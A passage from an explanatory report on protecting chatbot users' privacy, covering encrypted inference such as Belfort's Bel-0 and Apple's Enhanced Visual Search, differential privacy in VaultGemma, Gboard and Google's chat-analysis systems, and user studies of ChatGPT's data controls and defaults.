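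Engineers can replace these functions with simpler ones, but then must retrain the model. Lim and colleagues compare systems that run BERT-Base, a small, fairly old model that analyses text but doesn't write it. On graphics chips, a system that kept the original functions took 602 seconds, and one that replaced some of them took 344. A newer system, Tricycle, keeps the original functions and takes about 101 seconds. *EncryptedLLM* (2025) reports a speed-up of more than 200 times from moving GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from ordinary processors to graphics chips.

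### Ninety seconds to recognise a cat

In July 2026, participants in a hackathon at the IETF demonstrated a program that decided whether an encrypted picture showed a cat. The picture was 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of an icon.

The whole process took 90.1 seconds, including 77.8 seconds of computation on the server, according to IETF's *Hackathon*, the slide that presented the demo. The program answered "cat", with a probability of 65.7%. The encrypted picture was about 192 MB, more than 60,000 times the size of the original, which has 3,072 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes. The user also had to supply about 1.8 GB of evaluation keys, which let a server compute on encrypted data without being able to decrypt it. The server can store these keys for later requests.

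The demo's 90 seconds include the upload, so the connection must have been fast. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, a phone would take about two and a half minutes to send the picture alone and 24 minutes to send the keys. The server used an ordinary processor, so better hardware would cut the computing time. But a phone would have recognised the cat almost instantly without a server.

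### Bel-0, a chatbot that can't read its users' questions

Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography lab in Leuven, released Bel-0, a chatbot that answers entirely under homomorphic encryption, on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that anyone can download, on eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). Earlier that year, Lim and colleagues had still described generating text this way as an open problem, so Bel-0 is a real advance.

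Bel-0 starts to answer within five seconds and then produces 1.7 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). An answer of 100 words, or about 130 tokens, takes about 80 seconds. According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, Bel-0 serves only one person at a time, limits questions to 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words, and doesn't carry anything over from one question to the next. The woman's question about the lump would fit, but she couldn't ask a follow-up.

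Bel-0 transfers much less data than the cat demo, about 1.4 MB for a question and a 100-token answer. The problem for users is that, as Belfort acknowledges, the model falls far short of the best current ones in reasoning and knowledge. A laptop can already run a model of the same size, as it did for the eight people who installed Rescriber, and would run it faster and without a server. Homomorphic encryption will give people with a good laptop something new only when it can run models too large for the laptop. Belfort plans versions with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

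### The shared key

Bel-0's encryption appears to be sound, but it doesn't protect users of the public preview. They all share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed, a value from which anyone can generate that key. Anyone who obtains an encrypted question can therefore read it, including Belfort, whose servers receive every question.

The preview uses a shared key. De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key, but that is planned for later releases. Belfort discloses the shared key in its list of limitations and describes the preview as suitable only for test data.

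On the demo's front page, Belfort invites visitors to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud" and suggests sensitive subjects, including lab results and family history. A small warning below tells them not to submit real sensitive data. A woman with a lump and a sister who had cancer at 38 has the kind of question the page invites. If she misses the warning, she will send her question in a form that Belfort can decrypt, believing that nobody can. The demo therefore fails the fourth requirement, that a protection should match what the screen implies, for the kind of question where that matters most.

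Belfort had a practical reason for sharing the key. The server needs a separate set of evaluation keys for each secret key, and one set takes up about 45 GB. If a million users each had their own secret key, Belfort would have to store 45 million GB, and each user would first have to upload 45 GB, which takes ten hours at 10 megabits per second. Testers have already used Bel-0 with their own keys, so the method works without a shared key. But a lay user is unlikely to put up with a ten-hour upload before her first question, and may not have 45 GB free on her phone, so Belfort will have to shrink the keys or hide the process from users before the version with individual keys suits the public.

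### What the encryption doesn't cover

Even with individual keys, the server would see when a request arrived, how large it was and which network address it came from. The user would also have to trust the app, because it holds the key and handles the question before encrypting it. Investigators could still find the question in the history Bel keeps on her phone.

Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove that the server did what the user asked. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which keeps data hidden, from integrity, which assures the user that the computer ran the intended program. Bel-0 provides only confidentiality, so Belfort could switch to a cheaper model and the user would still receive a properly encrypted answer. Belfort points out that conventional AI services don't offer proof of integrity either. This is true of ordinary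 chatbots, but a TEE with attestation does give the user evidence of which software is running. Someone asking a medical question has reason to care about both confidentiality and integrity.

Belfort estimates that Bel-0 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar if several users shared one B200 chip, so a 100-word answer would cost nearly five cents. At that rate, the $11.20 a month that Zou's respondents would pay to avoid human review would buy about 240 such answers, or eight a day, which is enough for many people. But they would get a much weaker model, and Belfort hasn't yet built the multi-user version.

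### Looking up a landmark in an encrypted photo

Homomorphic encryption works much better for small jobs that consist mainly of multiplying and adding. Apple uses it for one such job, Enhanced Visual Search, on a very large number of phones. The feature came with iOS 18 in 2024 and lets people find their photos by the name of a landmark, such as a cathedral they visited. Apple says it works as follows:

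1. A model on the phone checks whether part of a photo might show a landmark. If so, it turns that part into a list of numbers that describes how it looks. Two pictures of the same cathedral produce similar lists.
2. The phone encrypts the list and sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple. The photo itself stays on the phone.
3. Apple's server compares the encrypted list with the lists for landmarks in its index, and sends back encrypted results.
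4. The phone decrypts the results, picks the best match and labels the photo.

The third step takes little computation because each comparison is only a weighted sum. If the phone's list were 3, 1, 2 and a landmark's list were 2, 0, 5, the server would compute 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 16, and a higher score would mean a closer match. The server never has to multiply the result of another multiplication, and it doesn't need a softmax. The phone tells the server which section of the index to search, so the server doesn't search all of it. The choice of section could reveal something about the photo, so phones also send fake requests to hide the real ones.

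Technically, this is close to what lay users need. It requires no setup, is free, doesn't noticeably slow the phone and keeps the photo's content from Apple. But it caused a dispute because Apple had switched it on without asking. In late December 2024 Jeff Johnson, who develops apps for Apple devices, noticed the setting and complained publicly. He argued that people should decide for themselves how much risk to accept with their photos. He said he had no use for the feature, so even a small risk wasn't worth it to him. Some risk remains because users can't rule out a bug in the encryption software.

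Apple's documentation described the feature, and Apple said its protections prevent the company from learning about the information in people's photos. People could turn the feature off in the Photos app's settings. The protections answer the worry that Apple could see the photos, but not Johnson's complaint, which was about who decides. Many people assume the photos on their phone stay there, but the feature sent out data derived from them. People who would have been happy with Apple's explanation first heard of the feature from its critics.

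The second requirement, that a protection should work without setup, is a reason to turn protections on by default. It is a much weaker reason to start sending people's data, even encrypted, for a feature they never asked for. Asking permission once, the first time someone searched for a landmark, would probably have avoided most of the trouble, though the photos would have stayed unlabelled until then.

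### Compilers and special chips

Converting a program by hand to run efficiently under homomorphic encryption takes a team of specialists, according to *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026), and few companies have cryptographers like Apple's. HEIR, a free tool that Google built, is meant to automate the conversion. A developer supplies a trained model that works on ordinary data, and HEIR produces a version that works on encrypted data. Google wants this to take one click. The "non-experts" Google has in mind are software developers. Lay users would benefit only if more apps had such features built in.

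Kun describes four examples, all much smaller than a chatbot: recommending content, spotting credit card fraud, detecting intrusions in network traffic, and recognising the spoken phrase that wakes an assistant. Fraud detection is well suited to encrypted computation because the bank can't put its model on customers' phones without showing criminals how it works. The case for the wake phrase is weaker, since phones already recognise it themselves.

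Special chips are supposed to make encrypted computing faster. Slashdot reports that computing on encrypted data can take thousands or tens of thousands of times longer than computing on readable data, and that Intel has demonstrated a chip, Heracles, that does it up to 5,000 times faster than one of Intel's best server processors. If encryption made a job 10,000 times slower on that processor, Heracles would at best run the encrypted job at half the speed of the unencrypted one on the same processor. But providers run language models on graphics chips, which are far faster at this work than a server processor, so the remaining gap for a chatbot would be much wider. Belfort, one of Google's partners on HEIR, is aiming for dedicated hardware that by 2029 would make encrypted AI cheaper than running models on a company's own machines. Until such hardware arrives, a provider that wants to offer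 a strong chatbot without being able to read the messages will have to rely on TEEs.

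## Limit what training and usage statistics reveal

TEEs and encrypted computation protect a message while a model answers it, but not when the provider later trains a model on it or counts it in a statistic. Differential privacy covers these later uses. It gives a numerical limit on how much an outsider can learn about one person from a trained model or a published figure, although interpreting that number takes some care.

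### How often models repeat their training text

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google tested whether the company's Gemma models, which anyone can download, had memorised text from their training data. They sampled about a million passages from that data, gave each model 50 tokens from a passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact copies and copies with up to 10% of the text changed. Every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way reproduced some passages, though newer models reproduced fewer.

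The test probably overstates the danger to the woman, because a stranger would need to know how her message about the lump began to get the model to repeat it. But a different prompt might draw out text that the test missed. The training data was mostly web pages, code and science articles, so the results don't show how often a model would repeat chats.

An outsider can also learn about the training data without getting the model to repeat any of it. Oualha describes attacks that try to work out whether a particular record was included. If a hospital trained a model only on letters to breast cancer patients, confirming that one woman's letter was among them would reveal her diagnosis.

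### The definition, with two coins

Differential privacy compares two versions of the same dataset, D and D′, which differ only in that one of them includes a particular person's data. A procedure M, such as calculating an average or training a model, must involve some randomness. M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr stands for probability and *e* is about 2.718. The inequality must hold with the two datasets in either order, so any result would have been nearly as likely without a given person's data. Epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare failures.

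Randomised response, an old survey technique, satisfies the definition. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 women whether they have ever asked a chatbot about abortion. Each woman flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

A woman whose true answer is yes says "yes" with probability 3/4, made up of 1/2 from telling the truth and 1/4 from the second coin. A woman whose true answer is no says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and *e* to the power of 1.1 is about 3, so epsilon is about 1.1. Delta is zero.

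The researcher can still estimate the total. If 300 of the women have asked about abortion, about 225 of them will say "yes", and so will about 175 of the other 700, for a total of 400. The researcher subtracts the 250 that chance alone would produce and doubles the remainder to get 300. This estimate would typically be off by about 27 in either direction. With only 100 women, the error would be about 9, which is large when the true number is 30, so differential privacy works much better for large groups than small ones.

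### What epsilon lets an observer conclude

Epsilon caps how much a result can change an observer's belief about a person. The odds can rise by a factor of at most *e* to the power of epsilon, which is 2.7 for an epsilon of 1 and about 22,000 for an epsilon of 10. The table shows the highest probability the observer could reach, ignoring delta.

| Observer's belief beforehand | Ceiling with epsilon 1 | Ceiling with epsilon 10 |
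|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.995% |

With an epsilon of 1, a prosecutor who thought there was a 1% chance that a woman had asked about abortion would still think it very unlikely. With an epsilon of 10, the prosecutor could become nearly certain that she had.

These are worst cases. The proofs usually assume an attacker who knows everything in the dataset except the one record, and few real attackers know that much. A system with an epsilon of 10 may therefore protect people quite well in practice, but this would need to be tested, because the proof guarantees very little at that level.

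Epsilons also add up. If the researcher asked the same woman on ten different days, and she flipped new coins each time, the total epsilon would be 11. She would say "yes" about seven or eight times if her true answer were "yes" and about two or three times if it were "no", so the researcher could usually tell which was true.

### Training a model with noise

Training software repeatedly adjusts a language model's parameters so that the model predicts a set of examples better. Private training changes this process so that no single example can affect the model much.

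1. **Pick examples at random.** The software draws a batch from the training data.
2. **Limit each example's influence.** It calculates the adjustment that each example calls for and shrinks any that is too large. For a model with two parameters, an adjustment of 3 and 4 has a length of 5 (by Pythagoras). If the limit is 1, the software shrinks it to 0.6 and 0.8.
3. **Add noise.** It sums the adjustments and adds a random amount to each parameter's total, in proportion to the limit. An observer then can't tell whether any one example was in the batch.
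4. **Keep a running total.** The software updates the model, adds the privacy cost of this step to the total, and starts again. Engineers usually fix the final epsilon in advance and calculate how much noise a run of that length needs.

The third step is the reason private training takes so much computation. Google's VaultGemma has about a billion parameters, and although the noise on each one is small, the combined noise has a length of roughly 19,000 times the limit. To outweigh it, Google used batches of about 518,000 passages for 100,000 training steps. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, also reports that noise makes training less stable.

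VaultGemma's epsilon is at most 2, and its delta is about one in nine billion. It reproduced none of the passages in the memorisation test, even though Google built it with the older methods of Gemma 2. But it answers general knowledge questions much less accurately than an ordinary model of its size, scoring 11.2 on TriviaQA compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B. Sinha and colleagues rate its performance as similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

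Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. Google Research's dated list of posts, *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, shows no successor up to October 2026.

### Private models get more facts wrong

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that models trained not to memorise their data make things up rather than answering "I don't know" more often. They asked models to write Wikipedia-style articles and had another model check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real article supported 39.5% of claims from the privately trained VaultGemma and 50.4% of claims from Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had never seen those articles, scored 39.1%. The automatic checker didn't always agree with human judges, but in a separate comparison of two versions of one model, the judges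 also found more errors in the privately trained version.

The same researchers taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it recalled facts it had seen once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 13 or lower, it learned none, including facts it had seen 900 times. The test used only five facts at each level of repetition, so the thresholds wouldn't carry over to a large model. The overall result makes sense, though, because private training stops a model from learning rare information, whether that is a medical fact or one patient's secret.

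This matters to a woman asking about a lump, because she needs correct medical facts at least as much as she needs her chat to stay out of someone else's answer. A provider could avoid most of the damage by training on public text in the ordinary way and adding noise only when it trains on chats. When Ramesh and colleagues did this with an older model, the noise did not significantly harm what the model already knew, but the model learned little new. On recent AI topics, 32.9% of its claims were correct before the extra training, 31.6% after training with noise at an epsilon of 8, and 37.7% after the same training without noise.

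Sinha and colleagues also object to this shortcut because the noise protects only the data from the second stage. A company could truthfully say it trained a chatbot with differential privacy even if the model could still repeat someone's old forum post from the first stage.

### A passage is not a person

Engineers choose what counts as "one person's data" in the definition. VaultGemma protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. The software fills these sequences automatically, so one may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

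This works well for a secret that appears once on the web. But if the woman blogs about her treatment for a year, her posts might fill 40 sequences. Each sequence has its own epsilon of 2, and the proof guarantees almost nothing about all 40 together. The model could learn that a particular woman in a particular town had breast cancer, because the software treats that fact like any other that many passages mention.

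Copies also weaken the privacy guarantee. Google's sampling could put a document into the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy as a separate passage. For a document with seven copies, the effective epsilon is 14.

Google could have protected all of a person's writing together only if it knew who wrote each page, which is impossible for most of the web. A chatbot provider knows which account each chat came from, so it has much less excuse for protecting only single messages.

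### Google's keyboard

Gboard, the keyboard on many Android phones, predicts the next word and corrects typing errors. To do this well, it has to learn from what people type, including messages to family and doctors. For several years, Google trained Gboard's models with federated learning, the method that teaches Siri to recognise a phone's owner. Each round of training used at least 6,500 phones that were charging and on wifi, and each phone sent back only its changes to the model. Training often took more than a thousand rounds.

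Model updates can reveal what people typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) used Gboard's updates to recover the words with high accuracy, and often their order too.

Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the server. Suppose one phone's update is 5 and another's is 8. The phones agree on a random number, say 40. The first adds it and sends 45, and the second subtracts it and sends −32. The server can't work out either update from these numbers, but they add up to 13, the correct total. Real systems do this across thousands of phones and for every parameter.

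Secure aggregation doesn't limit what the total reveals, so Google also adds noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 Gboard models with this protection and a new rule that every future neural language model in Gboard must have it. It reports epsilons from 5.13 to 9.56 for seven models that choose between candidate words. The guarantee applies to each device, which is much closer to protecting a person than a guarantee for each passage.

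Only two of the models used secure aggregation, which slowed training, so for the others people had to trust Google not to examine individual updates on its servers. Privacy protection was also weaker for languages with fewer phones available for training. The Russian model, with about 6.6 million phones, had an epsilon of 5.13. The model for Portuguese in Portugal, with about 0.8 million, had an epsilon of 9.56 because each phone had to take part more often.

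Private training reduced quality much less for Gboard than for VaultGemma. In live tests, Gboard's private models for American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English did about as well as the non-private ones they replaced. A keyboard mostly has to predict phrases that millions of people type, and noise hardly affects those. A chatbot also needs facts that appear in only a few places, which noise is more likely to obscure.

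### What Gboard does now

Google has since moved the training off the phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each phone encrypts the training text itself and uploads it with a policy that lists the only programs allowed to process it. A key service inside a TEE releases the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in TEEs. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software are in a public log. The programs are open source, so outsiders can check that they add the noise.

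Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on who controls the data rather than where it is. Federated learning kept raw data on the phone in the old Gboard, and someone who had learned that meaning would wrongly expect the new Gboard to do the same.

The change lets outsiders check the program that processes users' data, whereas users could never check what the old server did with their updates. It also adds a risk, because the text itself now leaves the phone and its protection depends on AMD and Intel chips, in which recent attacks have exposed weaknesses. Users can still opt out.

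The new system also needs less noise for the same quality, because Google collects all the uploads first and then spreads each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. Google reports that an English model used a privacy budget of 0.215 on a scale called zCDP, about a third of its predecessor's 0.641. People typed at about the same speed with either. On the more commonly quoted epsilon scale, the standard formula converts those budgets to at most about 4.7 and 8.3, using the delta that Google used in 2023, so the improvement is real but smaller than the zCDP figures suggest.

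Gboard also has to discover new words without learning private ones. It counts the unfamiliar words that phones upload, adds noise to the counts and keeps only words above a threshold, so a nickname that one family uses should never be kept. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) describe the previous method's protection against a server that looked at individual uploads as weak, with an epsilon of 10 per device per day. Moving the counting into TEEs lowered epsilon to 1.1 per device per week, the same value as in the two-coin example. The new method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

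Google is also trying to depend less on the chips. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) introduces a system for usage statistics that combines TEEs with a new form of secure aggregation.

### How providers study chats

Providers want to know what people use chatbots for, and some publish what they find. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes four main steps in Clio, Anthropic's system for this. A model summarises each chat and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and drops small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 chats. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description of each group from a sample of its summaries. Another model then grades every description for privacy.

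Each of Clio's privacy layers probably catches much of what the others miss, but nobody can calculate how much private information gets through, because that depends on how well the models follow their instructions. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and found that all the layers can fail at once, revealing a user's medical history.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring fixes. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that let outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights. It also reported that outside auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker like theirs. Kairouz works at Google and co-wrote the paper on its rival system, so both sides have an interest in the answer. An audit that finds no leak is weaker evidence than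 a proof, because it covers only the attacks the auditors tried.

Google's system, *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), groups chats with a noisy method that releases only the centre of each group. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each of a sample of chats, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model step describes each group using only its most common keywords. The model receives no chats or summaries of them at this step, so it has no private text to repeat, even if it follows its instructions badly.

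The descriptions can be only as specific as the keywords, but they are still useful. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating or editing images. They found that people liked to see themselves bald or at the Met Gala, and that users named Rembrandt more often than any other artist. The total epsilon was at most 0.04, so each conversation could change the odds of any published result by at most about 4%.

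This protects users from people who read the study but not from Google, which still holds the conversations and whose reviewers can read some Gemini chats under its ordinary policy.

Google has gone further with Recorder, the speech transcription app on its Pixel phones. It analyses transcripts only from people who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that the phone encrypts the transcript, a model inside a TEE sorts it into a topic, and only noisy totals leave the TEE. The epsilon is 1 for each user, however many recordings they contribute. Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to what a lay user would probably want, because it keeps the text from Google's staff, protects all of a person's recordings together and asks permission first.

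### A true label can mislead

The published epsilons are hard to compare because they apply to different protected units. The last column of this table shows each epsilon multiplied for a person with more than one protected unit. The results are upper limits, and the actual leak should be smaller.

| System | What the epsilon protects | Epsilon | Ceiling for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | A passage of 1,024 tokens | 2 | 10 for five passages |
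| Gboard's word choice models, 2023 | A device | 5.1 to 9.6 | 10.3 to 19.1 for a phone and a tablet |
| Gboard's new words, 2025 | A device for one week | 1.1 | 57 for a device over a year |
| Recorder's topics | A user | 1 | 1 for any number of recordings |
| Gemini image study | A conversation | 0.04 | 4 for 100 conversations |

A company could truthfully describe all five as differentially private. Google can reasonably defend its larger numbers by pointing out that the 2023 keyboard models were stricter than the US Census Bureau's published budget. But this shows only that large epsilons are common, and a census collects very different data from a keyboard.

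Lay users rarely compare epsilon values. The provider applies differential privacy on its own computers after users finish typing, so users have nothing to install and usually no setting that mentions it. They can refuse to contribute data where there is an opt-out, but they can't ask for a smaller epsilon. Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies in *SoK: Usability Studies in Differential Privacy* and note that the public mainly encounters the method through explanations of it.

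Those explanations tend to be vague. Nanayakkara (2023), in *Communicating Differential Privacy Guarantees to Data Subjects*, collected several from published sources. One called the method "the new gold standard", and another claimed that data "can no longer be traced to their source". None gave an epsilon, although Nanayakkara's experiments suggest that people respond to its size when someone explains it.

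Someone evaluating a product for lay users therefore has to ask for details the label leaves out. The provider should be able to state the epsilon, whether it covers a message, a device or a person, how often it resets, and who can read the data before noise is added. The epsilon means very little if the provider can't say what it covers.

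## Set defaults and controls that people use correctly

Users have no settings to adjust for differential privacy. They control other parts of their privacy with switches and buttons, which help only people who find them and understand what they do. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of Zou's respondents and Gemini for 25%, so ChatGPT's controls are the ones most people encounter.

### What ChatGPT's controls do

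The table combines three OpenAI help pages as they stood in late 2026: *Data controls in ChatGPT*, *Memory in ChatGPT* and *Ads in ChatGPT*. Popular Science is the source for the default memory setting.

| Control | How it starts | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model for everyone" | On for personal accounts | Turning it off stops OpenAI training on the user's chats | The chats stay in the history |
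| Temporary chat | The user chooses it for each chat | Keeps the chat out of history, memory and training | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | The user does it | Removes the chat from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Any memory that ChatGPT saved from it |
| Memory | On | Turning it off stops ChatGPT using what it remembers to personalise answers | Past chats, which can feed memory again if the user turns it back on |
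| Locked chats, where available | The user locks a chat | Hides the chat from the sidebar, search and notifications | The training setting still applies |

Other assistants differ mostly in how long they keep data. Gemini keeps chats for 18 months by default, for example, while Claude chats that Anthropic may train on are kept for up to five years.

Users can easily miss some of the gaps in ChatGPT's privacy controls. Even if a user has turned training off, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user gives one of the answers a thumbs up. Voice mode has a separate training control. A temporary chat can use what ChatGPT already remembers unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting.

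Suppose the woman with the lump has had a clear scan and wants ChatGPT to forget the whole matter. Deleting the chat isn't enough, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately. She also has to delete the saved memory and check for mentions of the scan in the memory summary, her archived chats, her uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Choosing "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up.

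Advertising has added more settings to ChatGPT. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on the Free plan and the paid Go plan. ChatGPT picks ads partly from the current conversation and, with personalisation on, may also use past chats and memory. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and OpenAI doesn't show ads in temporary chats or next to conversations about personal health. A user who turns personalisation off still gets ads based on her current conversation, which may surprise her if she thought the setting prevented this.

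### What people think the controls do

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British chatbot users without mentioning privacy during recruitment. They showed participants an invented, unbranded settings screen modelled on real apps and asked what each control would do.

For the training opt-out, 54% correctly answered that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned, and the remaining 10% expected training to continue regardless.

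People misread deletion in a similar way. About three-quarters expected deleted chats to be erased immediately, but OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days. More than half thought deleting their chats would also remove what the model had learned from them, including 32% who thought this would happen immediately.

These mistakes make people feel safer than they are. Someone who believes she can take a message back has little reason to change the training setting before she sends it. Deleting the history was the most common protective step in the survey, and 31% had done it. Only 29% knew they could opt out of training, and 7% had done so.

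Of the participants, 74% were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about training. Malki and colleagues suspect that they took "training" to mean ordinary improvement of an app, because the same people worried much more about their data leaking. The researchers also found in 2025 that no popular chatbot adequately explained memorisation in its interface, privacy policy or help pages.

### An experiment with nine controls

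The July 2026 study *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* measured whether controls make users feel protected, which is different from whether users understand them. The study examined 87 chatbot apps, found nine controls that users could operate, and recruited 354 American adults who used a chatbot for emotional support at least monthly.

Each participant imagined using a new chatbot to talk about anxiety, depression or a difficult relationship, and read short descriptions of four of the nine controls. They rated each control on a seven-point scale for how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be, compared with not having the control. They also explained their ratings in writing.

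The researchers then compared every control with deleting a conversation, the most common control in the apps. An odds ratio of 0.25 means that a control's odds of a higher rating were a quarter of the odds for deletion. Suppose 80 people in 100 said that deletion would make them feel more protected, or odds of 4 to 1. For a control with a ratio of 0.25, the odds would be 1 to 1, or 50 people in 100. For a control with a ratio of 0.62, the figure would be about 71 people.

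| Control | Feeling protected | Willingness to use | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete account and data | 1.11† | 1.07† | 0.74† |
| Extra login step, such as a texted code | 1.05† | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Anonymous chat, which stays out of the history | 0.62 | 0.71† | 0.81† |
| Choice of private or shareable chats | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Use without an account | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Local-only processing | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
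| Memory switch | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.93† |
| Training opt-out | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

† No statistically significant difference from deleting a conversation.

Local-only processing is the only control in the table that keeps the text from the provider altogether, yet people felt more protected by a delete button, which works only if the provider deletes the data as promised. Many participants didn't know what "local" meant. One thought it made the chatbot faster, and another thought it controlled whether the AI could use knowledge from the cloud. Some who did understand it expected a less capable chatbot, which is generally correct.

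The preference for deletion is partly reasonable, though. Several participants worried about people close to them, including a "snoopy spouse" and relatives who knew the phone's password. Deleting a chat or adding a login step can stop those people from reading it, but running the model on the phone or opting out of training doesn't.

The training opt-out ranked last for protection, partly because many participants hadn't considered that a company might train on their conversations until they read about a setting to prevent it. Some then doubted that the setting would work and feared that their words would turn up in strangers' chats whatever they chose. Others couldn't tell whether training would affect only their own chatbot or everyone's. Twenty-four participants objected that the company would profit from their distress and give them nothing in return.

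The researchers conclude that simply offering the opt-out made people afraid. The written answers support this for some participants, but the odds ratios can't show it, because they compare the opt-out with deletion rather than with having no control. The descriptions also left out whether training was on by default. The results probably understate the confusion among ordinary users, since the researchers excluded anyone who misidentified two or more of the controls they had just read about.

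About a third of participants wrote that controls, especially deletion, would let them be more honest with the chatbot. About a third, including some of the same people, doubted that the controls would work as promised. More honesty is welcome if the controls do what people think they do. But many of Malki and colleagues' participants misunderstood deletion, so a delete button may also lead people to confide things that they can't fully delete.

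### What people give up by refusing

People may avoid even a clear control if using it means losing a feature. In 2023, when opting out of training in ChatGPT also turned off chat history, one person interviewed by Zhang and colleagues described accepting training as "something mandatory". OpenAI has since separated the two settings, so users can now refuse training and keep their history.

But the setting covers the whole account. Six of Zhang and colleagues' participants had expected to opt out one conversation at a time, as with a browser's incognito mode. Temporary chat comes close, but if a user later saves the chat, the account's training setting applies to it again. To keep one conversation about her scan and exclude it from training, the woman has to turn training off for all her conversations, including chats about recipes that she would happily share.

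Free users who don't want ads can choose an ad-free version of the Free plan, but it allows fewer messages and may remove tools such as image generation.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, looked for complaints of this kind in 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Privacy stood out for Gemini among the risks users raised, and people tended to describe it as a trade-off with something they wanted from the product. Reddit users are not typical, and the posts end in June 2025, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of complaints people make than of how common they are.

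### On by default, asked once, or left in settings

A designer can turn each protection on for everyone, ask people once whether they want it, or let them switch it on themselves in the settings.

| Choice | What happens to people who never open the settings | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | They get the protection | They may lose a feature without knowing why |
| Ask once | They get what they chose | They may answer before they know what they will type |
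| Leave it in settings | They go without | Few people find the switch |

Malki and colleagues' figures show how badly an opt-out switch can work for training. On their five-point scale, 26% of participants rated their concern about training at 3 or more, but only 7% had opted out. So at least 19% of participants were concerned and hadn't opted out.

Training on users' data should be off by default, as it already is for OpenAI's business customers. People who are concerned about training might still agree to it if asked. A provider that leaves training off misses data from those who would have agreed, but it can ask them later. If training is on by default, the provider uses data from people who would have refused and can't easily remove it from the model.

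The strongest argument for training on users' conversations by default is that models improve when they learn from real conversations, and few people would agree to share theirs if a company had to ask. That may be true, but it is a reason to ask well and perhaps offer something in return. It also implies that many of the people now contributing would prefer not to.

OpenAI does ask users in one case, before it personalises ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that lets them accept or decline. In Europe, OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads but on its "legitimate interests" for training, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). It can therefore start training without asking, and users can object. This is an odd distinction from the user's side, because an ad preference is much easier to reverse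 than training.

Companies also shouldn't assume people would say yes if asked. Tran and colleagues found that even an offer worth $200 did not persuade ChatGPT users to give an AI agent, a program that acts on their behalf, unrestricted access to their data.

A one-time privacy prompt works best when the choice first matters. A woman who signs up to plan meals may agree to let her chats be used for training and saved to memory, then ask about a lump six months later. The assistant could instead ask about memory the first time it is about to save something, and show her what it would save.

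Some protections should stay optional because people disagree about what makes them safe. In the emotional-support experiment, 121 participants saw an account as a way to keep others out, while 110 felt safer if nothing identified them. An extra login step reassures the first group but worries the second, one of whom feared that it could legally tie the conversation to him. One participant also wrote that logging in "takes up a lot more energy when you're depressed". The researchers suggest offering the extra step to people who fear someone at home and explaining whom it keeps out.

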